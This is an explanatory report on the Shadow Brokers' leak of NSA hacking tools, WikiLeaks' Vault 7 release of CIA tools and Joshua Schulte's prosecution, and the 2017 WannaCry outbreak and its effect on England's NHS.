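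| December 2016 | Direct sale of single tools | 1 to 100 bitcoin each, or 1,000 for everything | Included in the 10 bitcoin above, if anyone paid |
| January 2017 | Windows tools | 750 bitcoin | No known sale |
| June 2017 | Monthly subscription to new material | 100 units of the cryptocurrency Zcash, a little over $20,000 | Unknown |

The auction terms were very unfavorable to bidders. Everyone who bid had to pay, but only the highest bidder would get the password, and there were no refunds and no closing date. The group later published a list of questions and answers, which the BreachExchange mailing list reproduced. In it, the group addressed why the auction had no escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive, and why it had told bidders not to trust it.

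The group said in October that the million bitcoin was the total at which it would release more files to everyone, as a "consolation prize" for the losers, according to SecurityWeek's *“Shadow Brokers” Wants 10,000 Bitcoins for NSA Exploits*. Many people had mistaken the million, about a fifteenth of all the bitcoin then in existence, for the asking price. In August, Symantec had described the offer in much the same way as the group later did, so the group did not invent its explanation afterwards.

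The December sale ran on a site hosted on ZeroNet, a network with no central server for the authorities to shut down. Someone using the name Boceffus Cleetus publicized it in a blog post written in an exaggerated rural American dialect. The site carried a file signed with the same cryptographic key as the August dump, as The Hacker News' *Remember The Shadow Brokers?* (2016) reported, so the seller was almost certainly the original group. It sorted the tools into types such as exploits and implants, and let visitors view screenshots before buying. Security Affairs' *The Shadow Brokers are offering the NSA arsenal for direct sale* lists the prices. By January the group had received only about 10 bitcoin in total, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow Brokers say goodbye, leak a batch of Windows hacking tools*. That was worth roughly $8,000.

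After WannaCry made the Shadow Brokers famous, they announced a "Data Dump of the Month" for subscribers, promising exploits for browsers, phones and newer versions of Windows, as well as data stolen from banks and from foreign nuclear and missile programmes. The offer was awkward for security researchers, because paying might have let them get the flaws fixed before anyone was attacked. A few, including Matthew Hickey of Hacker House, started raising money for a subscription and collected $3,906.62 in 36 hours. They cancelled the plan because lawyers warned them about buying stolen tools from criminals, according to crypto.news' *Shadow Brokers’ Response Team Cancels its Crowdfunded Bid for NSA Exploit Tools*. Subscriptions were payable in Zcash, which can hide the payer, recipient and amount, so outsiders could not add them up as they had the bitcoin bids. The group fell silent later in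 2017, and none of the promised material is known to have caused an outbreak like WannaCry.

### Where the files came from

Whoever took the files from the NSA may not have published them. An employee could have copied them and then been hacked, or a foreign spy service could have passed them to someone else. Evidence about who took the files is therefore only limited evidence of who the Shadow Brokers were.

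Within days, Snowden suggested that somebody had forgotten to remove the tools from a staging server and that a rival had found them there. NSA hackers work through these outside computers instead of attacking from the agency's own network, and they are supposed to remove their tools after an operation. In September 2016 Reuters reported that investigators were looking into an operative's "mistake", according to *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia.

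A forgotten server could explain the leak of the firewall tools, though Weaver had doubts. The archive contained five versions of one set of implants, along with help text and configuration files that an operator would not need on an attack server. He thought the material was "the kind that probably never leaves the NSA". The later releases fit the theory less well. Schneier noted that the Windows tools lacked the identifying information found in the firewall and mail server files, and that the SWIFT notes seemed to come from an internal NSA computer. He concluded that the material almost certainly came from several places within the agency, which makes it unlikely that a single careless operator exposed all of it.

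Investigators also looked at Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked with the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, between 2012 and 2015. The FBI arrested him in August 2016, two weeks after the first dump, and accused him of taking home about 50 terabytes of data. Martin cannot have been the only person behind the Shadow Brokers, because the group kept posting signed messages while he was in custody. Schneier thought someone might have hacked Martin, or that Martin might have given the files away. In 2019 Martin pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information and received nine years in prison. Prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to the Shadow Brokers.

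The Washington Post reported that a second employee of the same unit had taken hacking tools, in a breach that the NSA discovered in 2015. That description fits Nghia Pho, a developer in the unit who pleaded guilty in December 2017 to keeping classified material at home and was later sentenced to five and a half years in prison. American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had taken NSA files from Pho's home computer using the Kaspersky antivirus program installed on it. Kaspersky denied helping Russian intelligence. It said that in 2014 its software had collected an archive from a computer matching that description because the archive contained malware, and that it had deleted the files once it saw what they were. If the newspapers were right, Russian intelligence had some NSA tools by 2015, but nobody has shown publicly that these were the tools the Shadow Brokers published.

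The dates of the files make Martin and Pho slightly less likely to be the source. Both had access to NSA material until 2015, but everything the Shadow Brokers published was from around 2013 or earlier. A thief who copied either man's collection in 2015 would probably have had newer files, and newer tools would have sold for more. The dates fit better with someone who lost access in 2013. Weaver suggested that the NSA might have accidentally cut off an intruder that year during its hurried search for sources after Snowden's disclosures. The group could also have held back its newest files, as it claimed to have done when it advertised the subscription.

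### A sale that failed

The Shadow Brokers always said that they wanted money. In their January 2017 farewell they wrote that "it always being about bitcoins", and that their free releases and political talk had been "for marketing attention", according to Dark Reading (2017). Some of their behaviour supports this. Their own list of questions included a complaint that the archive was too expensive and should be sold in pieces, and in December they began doing that. They lowered their prices, showed samples and complained about the lack of buyers. They published the auction archive only after eight months without a serious bid, and the Windows tools only after a patch had removed much of their value.

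In August 2016, Schneier called the Shadow Brokers' auction "PR nonsense" and guessed that the second archive contained random data. When the group released the password in April 2017, the archive turned out to hold real NSA tools, and Schneier (2017) admitted "I was wrong" in *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools*. His admission concerned the archive, not the auction. The group could have had real tools and still held the auction mainly for publicity, and Weaver took the free release of the password as confirmation that the auction had been a stunt.

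The bigger problem for this explanation is that the Shadow Brokers tried to sell the tools publicly. They had Windows exploits that no outsider knew about, and a discreet sale of one or two to an exploit broker could have earned many times the 10 bitcoin they received. Instead they told the NSA that they had its tools and then published a list of the best ones, which probably led to the patch that devalued them. Inexperienced thieves might have made these mistakes, especially if they had stumbled on the files and knew no brokers, but the group kept the same public approach for almost a year after it had failed. Money may have been one aim, but it is hard to believe it was the main one.

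### A signal from Russia

The first dump came a few weeks after hackers leaked emails from the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the Democratic Party's governing body. US officials blamed Russia and were discussing how to respond. Schneier guessed that Russia was using the dump to warn the Obama administration against imposing sanctions, by showing that it knew where the NSA had been and could reveal more. The New York Times quoted a senior official who compared the dump to the horse's head left in a man's bed as a warning in *The Godfather*.

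Snowden was more specific, pointing out that spy services often hack each other's staging servers but had not previously published what they found. Anyone with the NSA's tools could match them to old break-ins and prove that the United States was responsible, including for attacks on its allies. IBTimes UK's *New Snowden documents confirm leaked cyberweapons do belong to the NSA* quotes his view that "circumstantial evidence and conventional wisdom indicates Russian responsibility". The October list of hacked computers fits this explanation well because it was worthless to a buyer and useful only for blaming the NSA.

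A threat of this kind explains why somebody would keep the files for three years and then publish a sample, but it explains the later releases less well. A government that wants to deter another needs to keep something back, and by April 2017 the group was giving away its best material. Obama had imposed sanctions over the election hacking in December 2016, so the original warning had already failed. Russia might then have published the rest as punishment, but the April release came more than three months later, after Obama had left office. Schneier himself recognized by May 2017 that Russia could have used the tools for its own attacks, or to detect NSA operations on its networks, and would have lost both advantages by publishing them. He still thought Russia was the most likely government, mainly because he could rule out the others, though this argument assumes that a government was responsible.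 In his view, Israel and France would not risk American anger, North Korea and Iran probably lacked the skill, and China was trying to improve relations.

The message of 8 April 2017 added some support to the case that Russia was behind the Shadow Brokers. The United States had just fired missiles at a Syrian airfield that Russian forces also used, and the Kremlin objected to the strike. The group released the auction password as "our form of protest", according to Slashdot's *Hacker Group Leaks 'NSA's Top Secret Arsenal of Digital Weapons'*. But the group wrote as disappointed supporters of President Trump, and many of Trump's real supporters opposed the strike too. Releasing the password also lost the group little money, because nobody had wanted to buy the archive. In the same message, the group argued that if it were Russian, it would have appeared in the US government's reports on Russian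 hacking. This is a weak defence, since officials might have had good reasons to leave it out. Still, American prosecutors have since charged Russian intelligence officers by name over both the DNC hack and NotPetya, but nobody over the Shadow Brokers.

### An insider's grudge

The theory that a disgruntled employee was responsible also appeared within days of the first dump, and *A Second Snowden at the NSA?* (Roberts, 2016) discussed it on 23 August. Former NSA staff told Motherboard's reporters that a current or former insider could be involved. By mid-2017 investigators were looking for a disgruntled former employee, in an inquiry that went beyond Martin, according to IBTimes UK, which cited CyberScoop. An insider could have collected files from several parts of the agency more easily than an outside hacker. Many readers also thought the group's broken English looked artificial, and its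 messages contained American cultural references.

Schneier's main objection was that whistleblowers behave differently. Snowden collected documents for a time and then quickly gave them to journalists, and the documents showed what the government was doing and to whom. The Shadow Brokers waited three years and published mostly code, without removing anything sensitive. This is a good argument that the source was not a whistleblower, but it does little to rule out someone who simply wanted to hurt the NSA. Such a person would not mind losing the tools' resale value and might well enjoy taunting the agency in public for a year. The long wait is harder to explain, unless the grudge began after the theft or the insider feared being caught while investigators were still looking into Snowden's leak.

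Schneier also doubted that a foreign government had published files from a spy who was still inside the NSA, because no other spy would trust that government again. If there was such a spy, he thought, the NSA had probably arrested them before August 2016. An insider could therefore have supplied the tools and a foreign service published them. This theory explains the internal files and the political timing better than an insider or a foreign service alone, but it can be made to fit almost any evidence.

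The evidence suggests that the Shadow Brokers wanted to damage or embarrass the NSA rather than make money, but it does not show whether they worked for Russia. TechCrunch still describes a Russian government operation as the most widely credited theory. Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, blamed Russia in the first week. By 2019 he was less certain, saying "I don't know if anybody knows other than the Russians" and adding that even Russia's involvement was not established.

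## Vault 7: the CIA's tools on WikiLeaks

On 7 March 2017, five weeks before the Shadow Brokers released the NSA's Windows exploits, WikiLeaks began publishing files about the CIA's hacking tools. WikiLeaks, which Julian Assange founded to publish leaked documents, called the collection Vault 7 and released it in 26 instalments over eight months. A jury later found that Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, had stolen the files, and he is now serving 40 years in prison. Schulte gave the archive to WikiLeaks, which decided what to publish and held back most of the working code.

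### The theft

From 2012 to 2016 Schulte worked at the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA unit that hacks foreign governments and terrorist groups. He wrote tools there and for a time helped run one of the servers used to build them. Prosecutors described the theft in *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. In March 2016 managers moved Schulte to another branch because of a feud with a fellow developer, and he lost control of a project. In April he used his administrator rights to restore his control. Managers noticed, warned him, and ordered another division to take over administrator rights from the developers.

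Schulte had already opened an administrator session on one of the servers, and it stayed open after the change. On 20 April, after his colleagues had left the office, he used the session to restore his rights, get into the backups and copy the unit's entire development archive. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April 2016 | Schulte copies the archive. |
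| 5 May 2016 | Having sent the files to WikiLeaks, he wipes his home computer's drives. |
| November 2016 | By now he has left the CIA and moved to New York. |
| 7 March 2017 | WikiLeaks publishes the first instalment. |
| March 2017 | The FBI questions Schulte and searches his apartment. |
| 24 August 2017 | Agents arrest him over child sexual abuse images found on his computer. |
| 9 November 2017 | WikiLeaks publishes the last instalment. |
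| 18 June 2018 | A grand jury charges him with the leak. |

WikiLeaks therefore had the files for ten months before it published any of them. It said it had reviewed them carefully, which may explain part of the delay.

### The CIA's internal review

In October 2017 a CIA task force reported to the agency's leaders on how the theft had happened. Prosecutors used excerpts from its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) as evidence at Schulte's first trial. According to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, Ron Wyden of the Senate Intelligence Committee obtained a redacted version from the Department of Justice and made it public in June 2020, when he asked the Director of National Intelligence what he was doing to improve security.

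The task force called the unit's daily security practices "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords and had indefinite access to old data. The unit had no effective controls on removable drives, and it did not separate most of its sensitive tools from one another. Even so, the network met all of the CIA's requirements at the time. The task force blamed a culture that put building weapons ahead of protecting them. The unit had not prepared measures to limit the damage if its tools got out.

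The CIA could not establish how much Schulte took because nobody had set up monitoring of user activity on the network. The task force estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It believed WikiLeaks had everything from the developers' internal wiki and from Stash, a store of source code. It concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have a folder called Gold, which held the final versions of all the tools. Gold was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. WikiLeaks had also published material from Stash even though Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use.

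The CIA discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, almost a year later. If someone had stolen the data for a rival state and not published it, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of most data on the agency's other operational systems. But US officials told Reuters in March 2017 that they had known of a breach since late 2016. The task force is the better source, because it could consult the agency's records and its account is more embarrassing to the agency. If it is right, publicly known cases are a poor guide to how often thieves publish what they steal, because this theft might never have come to light if the files had not been published.

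### Revenge or public debate

Prosecutors argued that Schulte wanted revenge on the CIA for the way it had treated him. Damian Williams, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, called the leak "retribution" in *Statement Of U.S. Attorney Damian Williams On The Espionage Conviction*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. The sentencing judge, Jesse Furman, agreed, saying Schulte was "motivated by anger, spite and perceived grievance" rather than altruism, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former CIA agent accused of sending classified information to WikiLeaks*.

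Schulte denies taking the files, so he has never given a motive. He told jurors in 2022 that the CIA and FBI had made him a scapegoat for an embarrassing leak, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported. He said investigators decided early that he was guilty and then looked for evidence to fit.

WikiLeaks gave a third account before anyone had publicly named Schulte. In *Vault 7* (2017), its press release for the first instalment, WikiLeaks wrote that its source wanted a public debate about "the security, creation, use, proliferation and democratic control of cyberweapons" and had asked whether the CIA's hacking went beyond its legal powers. It added that the archive had apparently circulated among former government hackers and contractors, one of whom had supplied parts of it, but prosecutors later proved that a serving employee had sent the files straight from his home computer. WikiLeaks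 may have been mistaken, or may have wanted to protect its source by widening the field of suspects. Officials told Reuters at the time that they were concentrating on contractors.

Revenge is the better-supported explanation. Schulte copied the archive within weeks of the transfer and the loss of his rights, while the only evidence that he wanted a debate is WikiLeaks' paraphrase of an anonymous statement. But a resentful employee can also sincerely believe that his agency needs more oversight, and either motive could have led him to WikiLeaks.

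Schulte's writings from jail are political, but they do not make him look much like a whistleblower. In 2018 he used smuggled phones to prepare what he called an "information war" against the US government, and he wrote of closing embassies and ending American "occupation across the world". According to a letter that prosecutors filed in January 2020, he also wrote that he would do this unless the government paid him $50 billion. He wrote this after more than half a year in custody, so it is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2016. Prosecutors did not accuse him of trying to sell the archive, though a foreign government might have paid a great deal for it while the tools were still secret.

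### Three trials and a 40-year sentence

The first trial began in February 2020. On 9 March the jury convicted Schulte of contempt of court and of lying to the FBI, but could not agree on the eight more serious counts, so the judge declared a mistrial on those. Schulte represented himself at the retrial in June 2022. On 13 July a new jury found him guilty on all nine counts. Judge Furman threw out one of them, obstruction of justice, in August 2023 because Schulte had not lied with the aim of obstructing a grand jury. He upheld four espionage counts and four hacking counts. In September 2023 a third jury convicted Schulte over the child sexual abuse images.

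Before the sentencing, Schulte's lawyers asked for nine years and the probation office recommended 30, according to Lee (2024), who covered the case for Inner City Press. Prosecutors wanted life. On 1 February 2024 Furman gave him 40 years, including 33 years and four months for the espionage and hacking counts. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press called it the longest sentence so far for disclosing national defence information outside traditional spying. Chip Gibbons of the advocacy group Defending Rights & Dissent told the Press Freedom Tracker that the government had used "an isolated and unpopular defendant" to gain new powers against journalists' sources.

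Schulte's known appeals since then mostly concern his treatment in a Brooklyn jail, where he complained of cold, hunger and lack of sleep. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2025) dismissed seven of these eight appeals in July 2025, finding no arguable basis for them, and let the eighth continue. It refused to reconsider in September, and Schulte then filed papers with the Supreme Court. No appeals court has publicly ruled on the espionage conviction.

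### What WikiLeaks published and what it kept back

The first instalment contained 8,761 documents and files, mostly pages from the developers' wiki. WikiLeaks said it would not distribute "armed" cyberweapons until people agreed on how to analyse, disarm and publish them. It also removed identifying details, including those of tens of thousands of CIA targets and attack machines. Federal Times' *Inside Vault 7* pointed out that WikiLeaks had previously published everything it received, even sensitive data about innocent people. Wieder (2017), a blogger who had criticized WikiLeaks for redacting too little, tried to open one of the program files and found only a notice that WikiLeaks was still examining it.

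New instalments appeared about once a week until September, and most were manuals. One described Weeping Angel, which the CIA had developed with the British security service MI5. It made certain Samsung televisions record conversations while they seemed off, but someone had to install it from a USB stick. Another described Brutal Kangaroo, which used infected USB drives to reach computers with no internet connection.

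In March 2017 WikiLeaks published 676 source code files from Marble, a program that scrambled text inside the CIA's malware so that antivirus software and investigators would not recognise it. The files included a tool for reversing the scrambling, which investigators could use to read text in CIA malware they had already collected.

WikiLeaks was less careful in describing the files than in redacting them. It gave many readers the impression that the CIA had broken the encryption of messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. The tools instead took over the phone itself, as the Council on Foreign Relations explained, where an intruder can read the screen. Because Marble contained examples in Russian, Chinese and other languages, WikiLeaks also presented it as a way to make CIA attacks look like other countries' work. Specialists who examined the code thought its main purpose was probably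 to avoid antivirus software.

WikiLeaks offered to give software makers technical details of the flaws if they accepted what it called a standard industry disclosure plan. Such plans usually give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. On 19 March Assange said that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had received details, while Google and some others had only acknowledged the first message. He blamed the delay on the companies' classified work for the US government. He had some grounds for this, since employees with security clearances cannot freely handle leaked secrets. But WikiLeaks had received the files in spring 2016 and apparently did not approach the companies until after it began publishing ten months later, time the companies could have used to fix the flaws.

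Without waiting for WikiLeaks, Cisco moved staff from other projects to study the published documents. By 20 March 2017, they had found a vulnerability that could let an attacker take control of 318 models of its switches, the devices that direct traffic within a network. Cisco had no patch ready and could only advise customers on how to protect themselves in the meantime.

Cisco's engineers found the flaw from the published pages, without the CIA's exploit, and a capable attacker could have done the same. Withholding the code made such an attack slower and harder, but not impossible. The discovery also shows that WikiLeaks overstated the safety of its Vault 7 publications in November, when it wrote that they contained no zero-days or similar vulnerabilities that others could reuse.

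### Hive and its reuse

On 9 November 2017 WikiLeaks began a second series, Vault 8, which it said would contain source code. The only release was the code and development logs of Hive, the system through which CIA operators communicated with their implants. WikiLeaks had published Hive's manuals in April. WikiLeaks' *Vault 8* (2017) said that the code would help journalists and investigators identify the CIA's infrastructure.

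Like Hacking Team's RCS, Hive used relay servers to hide who was receiving the stolen data. The implant contacted a website on a rented server, which passed all its traffic to a hidden CIA server. The hidden server checked whether each visitor presented a particular kind of digital certificate. It forwarded data from implants, which had the certificate, to the operators and showed everyone else a harmless website. Some of the certificates falsely named Kaspersky, so a victim who examined the traffic might have suspected the wrong organisation.

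Hive let attackers discreetly control machines they had already broken into. In January 2023, more than five years after WikiLeaks published Hive's code, researchers at the Chinese company 360 Netlab reported malware that somebody had built from it. They named the malware xdr33. It infected network equipment from the American company F5, where it could copy files, watch traffic, carry out commands and serve as a base for further intrusions. As with Hacking Team's leaked spyware, patches could not prevent this kind of reuse.

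### Damage to the CIA

The documents helped outsiders recognise the CIA's past work. Symantec had been following a hacking group it called Longhorn since 2014 and had linked it to attacks on 40 targets in 16 countries. It already suspected that a government was behind the group, and it found that Longhorn's tools closely matched those in the Vault 7 files, which pointed to the CIA. A CIA audit found that the release had compromised 91 of the more than 500 tools in use in 2016.

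In court, a former CIA deputy director called the leak a "digital Pearl Harbor". Prosecutors said that it had cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars, put its staff and informants at risk, and immediately damaged its ability to gather intelligence abroad. Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* quotes a Washington Post report that the CIA had to shut down some operations. Most of the details are secret, so outsiders cannot check the cost or the danger to individuals, and prosecutors seeking a life sentence had reason to stress both. But the CIA could no longer trust 91 of its tools, and replacing them and finding out which operations they had exposed would alone be very expensive.

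In April 2017 the CIA's director, Mike Pompeo, called WikiLeaks a "hostile intelligence service". Yahoo News reported in 2021 that officials had considered kidnapping or killing Assange, but dropped the plans after legal and moral objections.

### Why no mass outbreak followed

Vault 7 consisted mostly of documents, which save an attacker much less work than finished code. The code it did contain was for hiding or controlling malware, not for breaking into systems. WikiLeaks published no working exploit like EternalBlue, the NSA tool behind WannaCry. On the day of the first Vault 7 release, Motherboard noted the contrast with the Shadow Brokers' working exploits.

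Many of the tools would have been poorly suited to a worm. Schulte's unit built some for operations in which a person with access to the target's network helped carry out the attack. Several others needed a USB stick or existing access to the machine. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that most analysts did not find the tools particularly sophisticated, and that CIA programmers had reused techniques many others already knew. Apple said it had already fixed many of the flaws disclosed in the first instalment, and that one iPhone flaw in a later release affected only a model from 2008.

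The unpublished material may have been more dangerous. At both of Schulte's leak trials, prosecutors had an FBI agent read out a passage in which Schulte claimed that Vault 7 contained "numerous zero days". He wrote that, if released, they could make NotPetya "look like child's play", according to emptywheel's *How Josh Schulte Got Judge Jesse Furman to Open a File*. Schulte knew the tools well, but he often made threats and may have exaggerated. If the CIA's task force was right that WikiLeaks never had the Gold folder, which held the finished versions, WikiLeaks had less to release than Schulte implied. But it did have source code from Stash, and a skilled programmer might have turned some of that into working weapons. WikiLeaks has published nothing from the archive since Hive.

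## The WannaCry outbreak of May 2017

On 12 May 2017, four weeks after the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's Windows exploits, ransomware called WannaCry spread around the world within hours. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. WannaCry was also a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without anyone's help, and it used the NSA exploit EternalBlue to do so. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations, including dozens in England's National Health Service (NHS), had not installed it.

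### Why the tools suited a worm

EternalBlue attacks the part of Windows that shares files over a network. This part mishandled certain messages from other machines, which let the sender run code on the computer. The attacker needed no password, and the victim did not have to open an attachment or click on anything. Microsoft pointed out that ransomware usually depends on a user making that kind of mistake.

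DoublePulsar is an implant that the NSA paired with EternalBlue. It runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it has almost complete control of the machine. It accepts only three commands: one checks whether the implant is present, one removes it, and one runs whatever software the operator sends, which could be an NSA spying tool or a criminal's ransomware.

The NSA never meant EternalBlue to spread by itself, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald based partly on interviews with former NSA employees. WannaCry's makers added code that made each infected computer search its own network and the internet for other vulnerable machines and attack them. Most worms fail because they lack a way to break into many machines without a user's help. EternalBlue gave WannaCry one for Windows 7, then the standard system in many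 offices.

### Seven hours on a Friday

The outbreak began at 07:44 UTC and ended at 15:03, according to the reference article *WannaCry ransomware attack*. It hit British hospitals, Russia's Interior Ministry and Brazilian tax offices. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The Foreign Office (2017) later put the total at 300,000 computers in 150 countries. These counts are rough because outsiders mostly see internet addresses, and a whole office can share one.

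Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who blogged as MalwareTech, stopped the outbreak. Before locking any files, WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web domain, and it shut down if it got an answer. SecurityWeek explained this as a way to avoid sandboxes, the isolated machines on which researchers test malware. Some sandboxes answer every web request, so an answer from an unregistered domain would have indicated that a researcher was running the program. Hutchins registered the domain, a routine step for tracking infections, and new copies of WannaCry then shut down wherever they could reach it. Files already locked stayed locked. Other people released altered versions over the weekend, but the spread had slowed by Monday.

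Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, admitted that "to some degree, we got lucky". He and a colleague also credited American preparation for the country's light losses, but the timing must have helped, since Hutchins's registration took effect when it was only eleven in the morning in New York. In England, 29 of the 34 infected hospital trusts were in two NHS regions, and NHS England thought this was because WannaCry had reached those regions earlier in the day.

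The FBI arrested Hutchins that summer over malware unrelated to WannaCry, as The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea is blamed for global ransomware attack* reports. He later pleaded guilty to two charges, and the judge sentenced him to time served.

### England's hospitals

The best-documented damage was to the NHS, which runs its hospitals through local organisations called trusts. The National Audit Office found that WannaCry locked devices at 34 of England's 236 trusts. Another 46 were not listed as infected but reported disruption, often because they had switched off their own systems as a precaution or shared records with a trust that had done so. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

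NHS staff went back to pen and paper and shared information through WhatsApp on their own phones. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the total, and hospitals disconnected more to protect them, so some doctors could not get scan results from elsewhere in their hospital. Five trusts, including the one that runs the Royal London, a major trauma centre, had to send emergency patients to other hospitals.

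NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the real total at about 19,500, based on the usual ratio of follow-up visits to first visits. At least 139 people with suspected cancer had an urgent appointment cancelled. Nobody counted the cancelled visits to family doctors or the diverted ambulances. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, but they could report harm only if someone noticed it and linked it to the attack.

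Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) looked for harm in routine hospital records in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*. They compared infected trusts with uninfected ones during the week of the attack, using the rest of April to June as a baseline. Infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day, and their emergency departments saw 6 percent fewer patients. They also cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected.

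Deaths in emergency departments did not rise. This is only mildly reassuring, because only 310 people died in those departments across England that week, so a small increase at the infected trusts would have been hard to detect. The analysis also did not cover deaths on hospital wards or the later effects of delayed treatment. Ghafur and colleagues call mortality "a crude measure of patient harm".

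### What it cost and what it earned

Ghafur and colleagues valued the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million. The UK government had earlier put the cost to the NHS at £92 million. Most of the difference is the government's estimate of £73 million for IT work, which Ghafur and colleagues left out. The government calculated the remaining £19 million, for lost care, by assuming that WannaCry had disrupted 1 percent of all NHS services for a week. Ghafur and colleagues covered only hospitals, but their figure is the better estimate of lost hospital care because they measured the actual fall in activity. The £92 million covers more, but the health department had only a few anecdotal reports of IT costs and estimated the rest from each organisation's size and the severity of its disruption.

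Estimates of the worldwide cost are even less reliable. Bossert wrote that the attack "cost billions", according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017), and others have often repeated a figure of $8 billion. The cost is uncertain even for a single health service with good records, so these totals are best read as a rough indication of scale.

The attackers made very little money. WannaCry directed all its victims to the same three bitcoin addresses, which had received about $140,000 by the time someone emptied them in August 2017. Bossert said that paying did not unlock a victim's computer, and that victims stopped paying once this became known. No NHS organisation paid the ransom.

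### The attribution to North Korea

On 19 December 2017, Bossert formally blamed the North Korean government for WannaCry at the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack*. Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan supported him. The Foreign Office said it was "highly likely" that the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group, was responsible. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over WannaCry and other attacks.

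Some of the evidence about who was responsible is classified, but Symantec had published much of it in May. Its researchers found three pieces of malware linked to Lazarus on the network of an early WannaCry victim. Two were variants of a tool from the destructive attack on Sony Pictures. WannaCry also shared code with a program that Lazarus had used against banks. Symantec concluded that Lazarus was very probably behind the outbreak, but said the technical details could not tie it to a particular country.

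The US and British governments described the motive differently. Bossert thought the attackers wanted "havoc and destruction" and that the money was secondary, because a competent extortionist would have unlocked the files of people who paid. The Foreign Office presented WannaCry as a way for North Korea to get around sanctions. The second explanation fits the earlier attacks better, since the group had already used the same ransomware on a handful of organisations, with instructions for paying. The attackers gave all victims the same three Bitcoin addresses, which made it hard to tell who had paid, but this looks more like poor workmanship than a plan to destroy data.

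### What the published exploit added

According to Symantec, the version of WannaCry used in earlier attacks was almost identical to the one released in May 2017, except in how it spread.

| Attack in 2017 | How WannaCry spread | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | With passwords stolen from the victim's network | One organisation, with more than 100 infected computers |
| From 27 March into April | With stolen passwords, after the attackers had installed other malware | At least five organisations |
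| 12 May | With EternalBlue | More than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries |

Before WannaCry used EternalBlue, it spread quickly once the attackers had passwords. In February it infected more than 100 computers within two minutes. But it could not spread from one organisation to another, so the attackers had to break into each victim themselves. At one organisation in the spring, they stole passwords, waited three days, scanned the network, waited another two days, explored further and then released the ransomware. EternalBlue made nearly all of this work unnecessary.

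The contrast between the early attacks and the May outbreak is strong evidence of what an exploit can do, because the ransomware was nearly the same, the group probably was too, and only three months had passed. Symantec would not have seen every early victim, but it is unlikely to have missed tens of thousands of infected computers. The group may have kept the early attacks small on purpose, perhaps to test the software, so part of the increase may reflect a change of plan. Even then, it could hardly have attacked 100 countries by stealing passwords one network at a time.

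The comparison is less informative about the effect of publication, because attackers could also find clues to the flaw in Microsoft's patch. Skilled developers often need only a few weeks to write an exploit for a known flaw, and WannaCry came 59 days after the patch. But nobody is known to have built a worm from the patch in the month before the dump, and Lazarus was still relying on stolen passwords in April.

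The dump also gave attackers an exploit that the NSA had spent years developing. EternalBlue at first crashed so many targets that NSA staff called it "EternalBlueScreen", after the blue error screen in Windows, and operators needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. The NSA gradually made it more stable, which is important for a worm because a crashed computer can't infect others. An exploit written from the patch in a few weeks might have worked, but probably not as well. Without the dump, there would probably have been no WannaCry outbreak in May 2017, though someone might have built a similar worm later.

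At the December briefing, a reporter asked Bossert whether the attackers would have succeeded without the published tools. He described how the government handles vulnerabilities but did not answer the question.

### Two months without the patch

EternalBlue did not work on computers with the March update. The National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT systems, had sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, but the health department had no formal way to check whether anyone had acted on them. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve.

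Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available. Early commentary often blamed Windows XP, an old system for which Microsoft had stopped issuing routine patches, but XP ran on only about 5 percent of NHS equipment. Some MRI scanners did have XP built in, and hospitals could not update them without the manufacturer, who was often unhelpful. Microsoft released a patch to all XP users only after the outbreak had begun. Even without a patch, a properly configured firewall would have kept WannaCry out.

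Some organisations delay updates because they run their computers around the clock, lack staff, or worry that an update will break a program they depend on. Hospitals have all three problems. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told The Washington Post that the NSA had been right to warn Microsoft, but that no senior official had told the public how serious this flaw was. A public warning might have persuaded more organisations to install the update sooner, though it would also have shown attackers which patch to study.

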